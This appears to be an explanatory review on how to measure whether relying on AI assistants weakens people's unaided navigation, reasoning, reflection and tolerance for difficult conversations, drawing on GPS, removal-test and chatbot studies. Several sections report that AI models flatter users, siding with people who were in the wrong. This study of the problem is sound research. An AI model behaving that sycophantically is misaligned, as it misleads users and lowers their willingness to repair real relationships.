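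Some of these outcomes are better evidence about capacity than others. The sense-of-direction result came from questionnaires, so it reflects how people rate themselves. People may also know little about a place simply because they were following directions when they first saw it. *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning* (2021) compared ten people who drove a route with GPS and eleven who drove it with brief spoken directions. When they drove it again without help, the GPS group made the right choice at 71% of intersections and the spoken-directions group at 84%. The GPS group had learned less about that route, but they may have been just as able to learn the next one.

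Wayfinding is closer to what drivers need if their phone dies. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested wayfinding in 817 people in the US, using nearly the same reliance questionnaire as Dahmani and Bohbot. Participants played a phone game in which they memorised a map, then steered a boat to a series of checkpoints without it. Earlier research found that performance in this game predicts how well people find their way in real streets.

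People who relied more on GPS did not take significantly longer routes (coefficient −0.02, interval from −0.07 to 0.03). The game did detect a small advantage for people who played more video games, so it could pick up weak effects. There may be a slight link with GPS reliance among women, but the paper reports the difference between women and men as significant in one place and not significant in another.

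Yavuz and colleagues suggest that their task and the mazes may draw on different abilities. Their players studied a map before setting off, whereas people in the mazes had to learn the layout as they went. In a third test, which falls somewhere between the two, Topete and colleagues had 61 people follow set routes around a virtual campus, then point towards buildings they could not see and place them on a blank map. People who felt a greater need for GPS did worse (−0.34), but reported use of turn-by-turn directions was not significantly linked to performance (−0.23). With so few people, the study could easily have missed a weak link.

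Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, showed 108 students a building in a street scene and then asked them to find it on a rotated map seen from above. Students who felt more dependent on GPS found it about as often and as quickly as the others. Eye tracking showed that their gaze stopped at slightly more points on the way (0.20), but this was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers conclude that dependence is associated with impaired spatial cognition, which is a strong claim given that the more dependent students did about as well at finding the building.

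The answer may also depend on when people started using GPS. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that older people who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests. The researchers note that these drivers may have formed their skills before GPS was common. In *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults of different ages and interpreted the results as consistent with a worry that younger adults are not fully developing navigation skills, which would be never-skilling rather than deskilling. But the survey relied on self-reports, and younger adults have also had fewer years to learn their way around.

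### Applying this to assistants

Studies of AI assistants could also reach different results depending on what they measure. One team might test whether Ruth can settle a quarrel alone, which is like testing whether a driver arrives. Another might test whether she understands why her sister is upset, which is closer to knowing the layout. A third might ask her how good she thinks she is with people. If the first team found no change and the other two found a decline, all three could be right, but a headline about any one result would mislead. A team that measured all three and reported only the worst result would mislead even more.

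The first maze also suggests how to design the unfamiliar tasks needed to test Ruth. She may get through the usual argument about Christmas with phrases she picked up from the assistant, so the test would have to include a quarrel in which those phrases don't work.

Researchers would need to know what people use the assistant for as well as how much they use it. Measuring the amount is fairly easy. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (*Spatial Cognition in the Field*, 2026) used a phone app to record how much 217 people in Canada and Australia used Google Maps over two weeks. People's own end-of-day estimates agreed well with the records (a correlation of 0.79) and were about three minutes too high on average. Reconstructing years of use from memory, as the Montreal drivers had to, is presumably much harder. Neither the recorded nor the estimated minutes were significantly related to sense of direction,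 but minutes don't distinguish someone following every turn from someone looking up a café. Time spent with an assistant would be just as hard to interpret if it combined looking up recipes with getting advice on family quarrels.

Few researchers have followed GPS users over time, although GPS is widely used. Only two of the 23 studies that Miola's team reviewed measured people again later, one after three months and one over three years. Drivers who have never used GPS are now hard to find, and all 13 people who returned for retesting in Montreal had used it between visits. AI assistants may soon be as common, and researchers would then struggle to find people who had never used one.

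## Measuring unaided reflection and persistence

The navigation studies could not rule out that people used GPS because they were already poor navigators. Researchers studying AI assistants can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets one before a removal test. Most removal tests have lasted minutes and used school exercises. They give fairly good evidence that people do worse immediately after losing an AI that answered for them, but they don't cover the kind of thinking Ruth needed for her two job offers.

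### A removal test with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Liu and colleagues randomly gave 191 of them a sidebar with GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, while the other 163 worked alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. In both groups, anyone who answered wrongly saw the correct solution. Everyone then did the same three final problems without the sidebar.

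Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a measure of persistence, separate from ability.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fractions | Fractions, with a pretest | Reading comprehension |
| People analysed | 307 | 585 | 168 |
| Final problems solved, AI group and controls | 57% and 73% | 71% and 77% | 76% and 89% |
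| Final problems skipped, AI group and controls | 20% and 11% | 10% and 7% (not significant) | 8% and 1% |
| Solved among problems not skipped, AI group and controls | 71% and 82% | 79% and 83% | 83% and 90% |

The first experiment's exclusion rules were flawed, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI could meet the second requirement by copying answers. The rules removed 41 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users, so the AI group kept the kind of weak solvers that the control group lost. If none of the people dropped could have solved any of the final problems, including them would give both groups a solve rate of 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the exclusions could account for much of the 16-point gap.

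The second experiment fixed this by giving 667 people three easy problems before anyone had AI and excluding those who solved none. The exclusions removed about the same share of each group (12% and 13%). The controls also had a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, which they lost when the other group lost the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, or about one fewer solved problem for every six people. It was about the same size among people who had solved all three pretest problems (78% against 85%). The difference in how often the groups skipped problems could easily be due to chance.

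In the third experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts, five with AI available and three without. The AI group solved fewer and skipped more, although skips now included any answer given in under five seconds.

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so the solve rate depends on both ability and willingness to try. The last row of the table, calculated from the two rows above it, roughly separates the two by counting only the problems people attempted. On that measure, the gaps are 11, 4 and 7 points. These gaps may understate the difference in ability, because people probably skip problems they would have got wrong, which raises the solve rate more for the group that skips more.

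### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the controls. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI, solved 89%.

Asking for answers may not have caused the worse results of those who did it, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it worked alone, just as the controls did, yet scored 12 points higher. The AI can hardly have caused that lead, so these people were probably more skilled or more interested to begin with. People who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups had similar pretest scores, but three easy problems can't measure how much someone cares about a study that pays the same for wrong answers.

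*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern in two other problem-solving studies. Users who kept thinking while the AI helped them did better alone afterwards, but the design could not show that their thinking was the reason. To test that, researchers have to control how the assistant helps, as the high-school mathematics experiment did with its tutor-like version.

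### Lost skill, missed practice or annoyance

A loss of capacity is the least likely explanation for these results, because almost no one forgets fractions in ten minutes. A shifted reference point could explain the extra skipping, but two simpler explanations are also possible.

One is missed practice. Just before the test, the controls had worked through about a dozen problems with corrections. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated an earlier one. The controls had already tried to work it out, whereas AI users might only have copied the answer.

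The other possible explanation is annoyance. Someone who loses a useful tool halfway through a dull task may stop trying for a few minutes. The controls in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it held only three familiar examples, so they lost little. If annoyance were the cause, the effect should wear off from one problem to the next. The fraction experiments can't show whether it does, because the final problems came in a fixed order with the easiest last.

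A third group that spent the first ten minutes on something unrelated, with neither AI nor practice, would help separate the possible explanations. If missed practice explains the gap, AI users should do no worse than this group. If they do worse at first but match it the next day, a passing reaction such as annoyance is the more likely cause. Only a deficit that lasted for weeks, and remained after everyone had practised equally, would suggest lost capacity. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even for hours.

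The later tests would need new problems. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a three-country study of how people judge claims, an effect that seemed to last a week among Americans came entirely from claims they had seen before. The researchers would also have to retest the comparison group every time. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) followed people's beliefs for two months after a conversation with an AI, and estimated that 62% of the change in the difference between two groups came from the comparison group.

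The few results from longer or different tests are mixed. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got AI help with mathematical proofs earlier than others earned higher homework scores, but did not do detectably better or worse on an exam without AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no harm once participants no longer had AI, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. However, the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just done with AI, so they could draw on information from the AI's answers.

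Two longer studies are less reassuring. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a mathematics learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning. Because nobody assigned AI at random, it relies on differences in how easily students could hand a problem to AI and whether anyone was supervising them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that people's accuracy on new items, tested right after they used AI, fell over several weeks. That study had no group without AI, so the decline could be due to the items or to participants losing patience.

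### Putting a price on help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, by Wu, Belem and colleagues, tested people before and after they had access to help. Each puzzle asked them to put six objects in order using five clues. In the first phase, everyone worked alone for about eight minutes. In the second, which lasted 20 minutes, some participants could press a button to reveal the correct position of one object. The third phase repeated the first. The simulated AI was always right, so it resembled a hint button more than a chatbot.

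The researchers randomly assigned the price of help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and a hint cost 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) in one group and 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents) in another. A third group had no hints. Varying the price is useful because it changes how much people rely on help without anyone telling them how to behave.

| | No hints | Expensive hints | Cheap hints |
|---|---|---|---|
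| People analysed | 42 | 39 | 43 |
| Hints per person | None | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain from first to third phase, correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in third phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The gains are ordered as one would expect if hints replaced practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference in gains between cheap hints and no hints is statistically significant only in a one-sided test with a 10% false-positive rate. Even the difference in the number of hints is just as uncertain. The clearest result is that people with cheap hints were slower afterwards, though just as accurate.

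To estimate how much each person's skill changed, Wu and colleagues treated skill as something they could not observe directly. They inferred it from accuracy and speed together, so a person who became faster without making more mistakes counted as more skilled. Skill in the third phase equals skill in the first plus a change, δ. The model predicts that change as follows:

expected δ = α₀ + α₁ × initial skill + α₂ × solo share

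Solo share is the fraction of the second phase that a person spent working before asking for a hint, or 100% if they never asked. The estimate of α₀, the expected change for an average participant, was 0.67, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation of the performance scores. Nearly everyone seemed to improve, so the study compares how much people learned, and it found no general loss of skill.

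People with a higher solo share improved slightly more (α₂ = 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). The number of hints made no difference after adjustment for initial skill. The researchers conclude that time spent thinking matters more than how often people ask for help.

This is plausible, but only the price was randomized, so keener solvers might have both waited longer and learned more. When the researchers also adjusted for each person's group, the estimate fell to 0.114 and its interval included zero. All four versions of the model they compared predicted new participants' results about equally well.

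### From fractions to a life decision

Unlike an answer to a fraction problem, Ruth's choice between job offers can't be marked right or wrong on the day she makes it. If she stops thinking about it after five minutes, she may have given up, or she may already know what she wants. She also has a lot at stake, so she might persist with this decision even if she would skip every fraction problem. A drop in persistence on paid exercises is therefore weak evidence about how she would handle her own problems. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, lists validated measures of unaided ability among the field's needs.

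One possible measure is how long someone spends on a personal dilemma before seeking help. Researchers could ask participants to think about a real decision, give them a button that opens the assistant, and record when they press it. They could also vary the price of pressing it, as in the puzzle study. *PAUSE* (2026), a questionnaire about AI use, includes a version that is easier to run, asking how often people turn to AI before they have "spent meaningful time framing the problem" themselves.

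Waiting time mostly measures reliance and willingness. Ruth might press the button after one minute because she needs a fact about pensions, then think hard for an hour. Someone else might wait 20 minutes while going over the same worry. People who know a researcher is timing them may also wait longer than they would at home.

A better design would begin with a period without help. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), a study of an AI that asks questions without giving advice, did this with people facing a major life decision. They wrote down their thoughts alone until they had nothing to add, then talked to the AI. Researchers can score the writing from the first phase as a sample of unaided reflection.

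### Scoring reasons written alone

Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues developed a method for scoring written reflection, called PROBE, in *Reflection Before Action* (2025). They asked 40 adults to write about a decision such as whether to have children or move abroad. Coders then sorted each thought into one of seven categories: belief, awareness of difficulties, feeling, intention, experience, insight drawn from experience, and alternative perspective. Breadth is the number of categories a person uses. Depth is the share of thoughts that include some reasoning. For example, one participant gave no reasoning for "The housing market is so expensive right now" but did explain that renting is hard because many landlords refuse pets.

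Participants used 3.2 categories on average, and about four in five elaborated fewer than half of their thoughts. The coders agreed well, scoring 0.69 and 0.79 on scales where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants rated their own breadth and depth at nearly 4 out of 5, higher than their texts justified, so self-ratings can't replace reading the texts.

A removal test could use the following invented task, along with a real decision of the participant's own:

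> A firm an hour away by train offers you a job. It pays £300 a month more than your present one, after tax. The train costs £85 a week. Your father needs help at home on Tuesdays and Fridays, and your sister already goes on Fridays. Write down what you would think through before deciding. Stop when you have nothing to add.

Suppose Ruth writes five sentences:

| Ruth's answer | Category | Elaborated |
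|---|---|---|
| The extra money would help. | Belief | No |
| If I can't do Tuesdays, my sister will have to, because Dad won't let a stranger in. | Awareness of difficulties | Yes |
| I'd hate the train. | Feeling | No |
| Last time I changed jobs for the pay I was miserable by spring, so I want to meet the team first. | Insight | Yes |
| I'll ask about working from home on Tuesdays. | Intention | No |

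Her breadth is 5 and her depth is 40%. Both are respectable, but her first sentence is wrong because the train costs about £370 a month, so she would lose money by taking the job. The sentence still counts towards her PROBE score, because PROBE classifies thoughts without checking whether they are true. A fuller score would record whether she noticed the fare and whether she gave reasons on both sides. A week later, researchers could ask what she had decided and what the best objection to it was, to see whether she had reached a view she could defend.

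Participants would need a different but equally difficult dilemma each time they were tested, because they might remember details from an earlier one. The people coding the responses should not know which participants had used an assistant.

### When a worse score is not worse thinking

A narrow answer may be deliberate. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) had an AI point out to 62 people which sides of a decision they were concentrating on, and ask why. In 27.6% of 232 such moments, people said they had chosen to focus on what mattered most. Others cited guilt, habit or the need to pay bills, and some did not know why. People may have made up these explanations, but a coder who saw only the text could not have told deliberate focus from the other cases. If Ruth writes only about her father, she may have thought it through better than someone who covers six categories.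 Tarvirdians and colleagues designed PROBE to show people their patterns of thought, and they decline to use it to judge the quality of a decision.

Scores can also rise when reflection has not improved. After a year of reading balanced answers, Ruth may have learned to mention feelings, practicalities and other people's views in every reply. Her breadth score would go up even if she no longer weighed any of them. But she might equally have learned a good habit. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes actors who used an AI that asked them questions about their characters. After losing access to it, they reported a fairly strong tendency to recall its style of questioning or ask themselves similar questions (4.87 on a seven-point scale). A count of categories can't show whether Ruth is thinking about them or just listing them. The hidden problem with the fare is more useful here, since a habit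 of covering every angle would not reveal it unless she also did the sum.

Length also distorts the measure, because people who write more have more chances to mention another category. A tired or slow typist will therefore look narrow-minded. Researchers could compare only the first 150 words of every answer, but would then miss the best ideas of people who think of them late.

### Sitting alone with one's thoughts

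Ruth might reflect less because she no longer likes being alone with her thoughts. In a well-known test of this, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, left people in a room with nothing to do for 6 to 15 minutes and reported that many gave themselves electric shocks rather than just think. If heavy AI users found sitting with nothing to do harder than other people did, it might look like a loss of the capacity to reflect.

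The original results don't support such a simple reading. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the data and found that people rated the experience as somewhat enjoyable on average. Of 42 people who had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock, 18 shocked themselves at least once, and 14 of those 18 said they did it out of curiosity or interest. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised by how little people enjoyed it, even with time to prepare a topic.

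Later experiments suggest that curiosity is the better explanation for why people shock themselves when left alone to think. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) offered participants a choice of mild, familiar, strong and random shocks. In the first of four experiments, 62 of 70 people shocked themselves during a 15-minute wait that they rated as slightly pleasant. Most tried every kind of shock, although the mild one should have been enough if they only wanted a distraction from thinking. People who were more bored gave themselves more shocks, so boredom probably played some part.

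The instructions also matter. *Psychological and physiological effects of applying self-control to the mobile phone* describes experiments in which people who could think about anything enjoyed it less, and let their minds wander more, than people asked to think about a pleasant event. On a bad evening or before a hard decision, Ruth already has something specific to think about. A more relevant test would leave her for 15 minutes with her own decision and her phone on the table, and record when she picked it up. Even if she left the phone alone, she might be thinking about something other than the decision.

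### Asking people whether they like to think

Need-for-cognition scales ask people how much they enjoy and seek out demanding thought. They are quick to complete, and people's answers tend to be consistent across items. The 16-item German version that Eder and colleagues used had an internal consistency of 0.83, where the maximum is 1. But a reliable questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing. Someone might enjoy hard thinking less than they used to and still do it just as well, so a lower score would show a change in preference, not a loss of ability.

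Questions about decline are more relevant but depend on people's judgment of their own skill, which may be poor. *PAUSE* asks whether people find it harder than before "to hold a long argument together" without help. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) describes a survey that questioned knowledge workers twice and found that those more dependent on AI also perceived more loss of skill. The survey did not test their skills.

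## Measuring tolerance for effortful human interaction

Patience with difficult people is harder to test than a skill like solving fractions, because the test requires a difficult person. Most researchers have used questionnaires instead. In trials of three and four weeks, they have asked people whom they would rather turn to, how satisfied they are with their social lives and how lonely they feel. Some of the answers changed, usually slightly. These questionnaires don't measure whether a user could listen to a sister's complaints for an hour as well as before.

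### Expected effort after one conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people in total. In the first, 228 adults described a personal situation and rated how much various kinds of support would matter from either someone close to them or an AI. They wanted understanding and validation much more from people than from an AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed a situation with either a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one, which set out several perspectives without taking sides. Participants rated the sycophantic assistant no better for information but higher for understanding and validation, the kinds of support that people in the first study preferred to get from someone close to them.

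The third study tested whether this changes how people view their friends. Each of 592 people named someone they would normally confide in, discussed the situation with one of the two assistants, and then predicted how a conversation with that confidant would go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18, where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (*d* = 0.27). Both effects were slightly larger for friends and relatives than for all confidants, including romantic partners.

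A *d* of 0.18 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had used the sycophantic assistant would expect more effort about 55% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.34, so the true effect could be close to nothing.

Participants made these predictions right after a single conversation, and none of them took part in the three-week study, so the data can't show expected effort growing over weeks of use, although the paper's full title ends with "over time". Nobody checked the predictions against real conversations either. A user might expect a talk with her sister to be hard work, but still set aside an evening for it and do well.

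### Three weeks with an affirming assistant

In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. The researchers chose topics where uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Ordinary use also includes recipes and spreadsheets, so its effects may well be smaller.

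As mentioned earlier, people with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (*d* = 0.26), but spent about as much time with others. Time is a crude measure of tolerance for effortful interaction, though. Ruth could still have lunch with her sister every Sunday but save everything they might argue about for the assistant.

The researchers suggest that people began to judge other people against the assistant. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt understood by other people, so the gap seems to have been smaller mainly because the sycophantic AI made people feel more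 understood. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else may have lowered both the gap and people's satisfaction.

There is also little sign that the effects built up. The shift in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the AI increased over time, and it also increased in the neutral group, though more slowly.

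A comparison with people who had no AI would be the most useful, but Ibrahim and colleagues report no figures for that group's satisfaction or time with others. That group completed only the first and last surveys, while the assistant users also answered questions every week. Satisfaction was lower with a sycophantic assistant than with a neutral one, but without those figures we don't know whether either group was less satisfied than it would have been without AI. The neutral assistant might have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged.

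### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these measures.

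In the trial, talking by voice instead of text, or about personal matters instead of other things, made no detectable difference to loneliness within a month. All nine groups used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one at all affected loneliness. Everyone could have become slightly lonelier, or slightly less lonely, without the groups differing.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how much extra time to spend. If a participant falls out with her sister in the second week, for example, the quarrel will probably make her feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't remove this problem, since the quarrel came later. People who trusted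 the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it, and such traits could lead to both heavy use and dependence.

Repeated surveys can show whether isolation or heavier chatbot use came first. PsyPost describes a study in which people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who had increased their use then tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. 404 Media reports a link between chatbot use and loneliness among more than 2,000 people surveyed quarterly for a year, possibly in the same study. If the influence runs both ways, part of the association in the MIT and OpenAI trial may be an effect of use. But a slow change such as a failing marriage could produce the same sequence by making someone isolated, then a heavy user, then more isolated still. To separate these explanations,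 researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example five minutes a day to one group and 40 to another.

A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal. New students are unusually keen to make friends, and the stranger could become one, so the advantage might be smaller for someone like Ruth. Still, people who choose the chatbot because it is easier may give up something that helps them more. The trial measured loneliness, not how well the students coped with a partner who was dull or slow to reply.

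### Preferences that shifted anyway

A later paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reached a more worrying conclusion from the MIT and OpenAI trial. It examined participants' answers, at the start and end of the trial, when asked whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
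|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fell 10.3% | Rose 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Fell 5.4% | Rose 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because the four outcomes that showed no effect did not include preference. Someone can become more willing to confide in an AI and still see their friends as often. Kirk and colleagues similarly found more attachment to the AI but no detectable change in loneliness or social connection.

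Fang and colleagues compared the groups with one another, while Shi and colleagues report how each group changed from start to finish. A change within one group can come from anything that happened during the month, including a general rise in people's opinion of AI. The non-personal group barely changed over the same month. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this suggests that the topic made a difference. But Shi and colleagues give no statistical test of the difference between groups. They also don't make clear whether the 10.3% fall is relative or in percentage points, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

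Shi and colleagues call the process path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices more likely. On their account, a user asks for help with a tense email, mentions how upset she is, gets a kind reply and begins to think of the assistant as somewhere to take her feelings. They argue that this is more common than deliberately looking for a companion. Some of the shift may be sensible learning about a new source of help, because the personal group had just spent a month finding out what ChatGPT is like to confide in and the non-personal group had not. Shi and colleagues fear that the shift will lead people to invest less in their relationships and get less practice at the skills these need, but the trial data they present cover only stated preferences.

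### How attachment to a companion develops

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied people who were already attached to an AI. They surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a chatbot with no special personality. They instructed the chatbot to listen, respond and keep its answers short, and let it draw on each person's earlier conversations.

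Participants at first saw the new chatbot quite differently from their own companion, but their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week. People who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new one. If attachment generally works this way, a user who loses one assistant could become attached to a replacement within weeks, and a researcher who removes only one app may leave the habit intact.

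The survey suggests a sequence. People who credited their companion with more agency, such as the ability to plan, remember and communicate, tended to feel more as if they were with a friend and to engage with it more. Those who engaged more were more attached and more dependent. But participants answered all these questions in one survey, so the order comes mainly from theory. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle steps, the feeling of being with a friend and engagement, about half of the statistical paths were no longer significant, which gives the proposed order some support.

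The study had no comparison group of people new to companion apps, so it shows how experienced users respond to a second chatbot, not how a first attachment forms. Only 84 of the 110 participants remained by the fourth week. If those who left disliked the chatbot, its average rating would have moved closer to participants' ratings of their own companions even if nobody had changed their mind.

Hwang and colleagues adapted a scale for Facebook addiction, in which "tolerance" means needing more and more of something to get the same effect. A high tolerance score in this study therefore suggests growing dependence on the companion. It does not measure how patient someone is with other people.

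### Expecting, preferring and putting up with

Like her preferences, Ruth's expectations and satisfaction can change while her tolerance stays the same. She may expect a conversation with her sister to be exhausting and go through with it anyway, which would show tolerance. Her satisfaction may drop because her sister has started to drink.

Tolerance can also fall while questionnaire answers suggest no problem. Suppose Ruth stops seeing everyone who ever disagrees with her. She may become more satisfied with her social life because her remaining conversations are all pleasant, and she may expect conversations to take little effort because she no longer attempts difficult ones. The loss would show only in a conversation that went badly, which she now avoids.

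The measures remain useful as early signs. If Ruth always prefers the assistant, and feels afterwards that she has talked about a problem enough, she may have fewer hard conversations and lose practice. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves suggest that fewer or shallower conversations could affect social skills such as seeing another person's point of view. To find out whether these skills have been affected, researchers have to watch people interact with other people.

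### Quarrels after sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by studying quarrels. It first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In cases from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

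In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported them or did not. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with an assistant over eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologising or changing their behaviour.

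| | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past quarrel | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The figures compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who did not. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. In the imagined quarrels, it made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether people thought a human had written it.

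Cheng and colleagues also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person. According to The Decoder, 75% of those who received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones. A letter is better evidence than a rating because the person has to put the apology into words. However, apologising in a letter for a study is still much easier than telephoning a sister who may hang up.

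Part of the difference may come from the comparison group. In the imagined quarrels, the non-sycophantic replies agreed with readers that the person was in the wrong, which could have made people more willing to apologise than no advice would have. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,099 people that compared sycophantic replies with neutral ones. They found that a single sycophantic conversation neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced perspective-taking. The two teams measured different things, so both results can be right, but together they suggest that the lack of pushback may matter at least as much as the flattery.

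In these experiments, a single exchange changed how people judged a quarrel and how willing they were to repair it. Someone who has just been told she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, however good she is at apologising. Myra Cheng, who led the research, worries in a Stanford article (2026) that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but a single conversation can't confirm a long-term loss.

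### Staying in a disagreement

Researchers could test Ruth's tolerance directly by seating her opposite a stranger who disagrees with her about, for example, whether parents should pay their adult children's rent. They would ask her to find out why the stranger thinks so and then sum up the stranger's view in two sentences. She could stop at any time without losing pay. The researchers would record how long she stayed, and the stranger would say whether the summary was fair.

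Measuring Ruth's tolerance would require both the time she stayed and her summary of what she heard. If she left after four minutes but gave a fair summary, she was quick rather than impatient. If she stayed for 20 minutes thinking about dinner, the time alone would overstate her tolerance, and the summary would show whether she had listened.

Strangers differ in how annoying they are, so a trained actor could play the stranger and follow a set plan, interrupting the participant once, misunderstanding her once and taking a long time to answer one question. Every participant would then face roughly the same difficulty. As with the written dilemmas, the topic and the irritations would have to change from one test to the next. The conversation should happen face to face, so that nobody can consult an AI assistant unnoticed.

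Even a well-run version of this test would not capture what makes family quarrels hard. Ruth may stay polite to a stranger she will never see again but quickly lose her temper with her sister. Leaving can also be the right decision if the other person is abusive, so the actor should be tiresome but never cruel.

### Choosing a slower human adviser at a known cost

Waiting is part of dealing with people, and researchers can measure how much money a user would need to accept it. They could offer the user advice on a problem of their own, either from the assistant now or from a human adviser tomorrow, with extra pay for choosing tomorrow. By repeating the offer with different amounts, they could find the smallest sum that would make the user wait. They would carry out one of the user's choices, picked at random, so that the choices have real consequences.

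They should also offer her the assistant's own advice with a day's delay. Without this, they couldn't distinguish a dislike of waiting from a dislike of human advice. In this example, the numbers are invented:

| Extra pay Ruth needs | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| To wait a day for a human adviser | £2.00 | £5.00 |
| To wait a day for the assistant | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Difference | £0.50 | £0.50 |

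The second row shows that Ruth has become less patient with delay of any kind, while the extra payment she needs to deal with a human has not changed. With only the first row, a researcher would conclude that she had turned against human advice, since the payment she required had more than doubled. If she had still needed only £1.50 to wait for the assistant in December, the difference would have grown to £3.50, and the change would be specific to people.

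Even then, Ruth might think that the assistant gives better advice. Researchers could reduce this problem by first showing her sample answers of similar quality from the assistant and the human adviser. The test measures preference and willingness in pounds, which is more informative than a rating from 1 to 7. To learn about her tolerance, researchers would also have to observe her with the human adviser, who might ask awkward questions or misunderstand her at first.

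### Repairing a real quarrel

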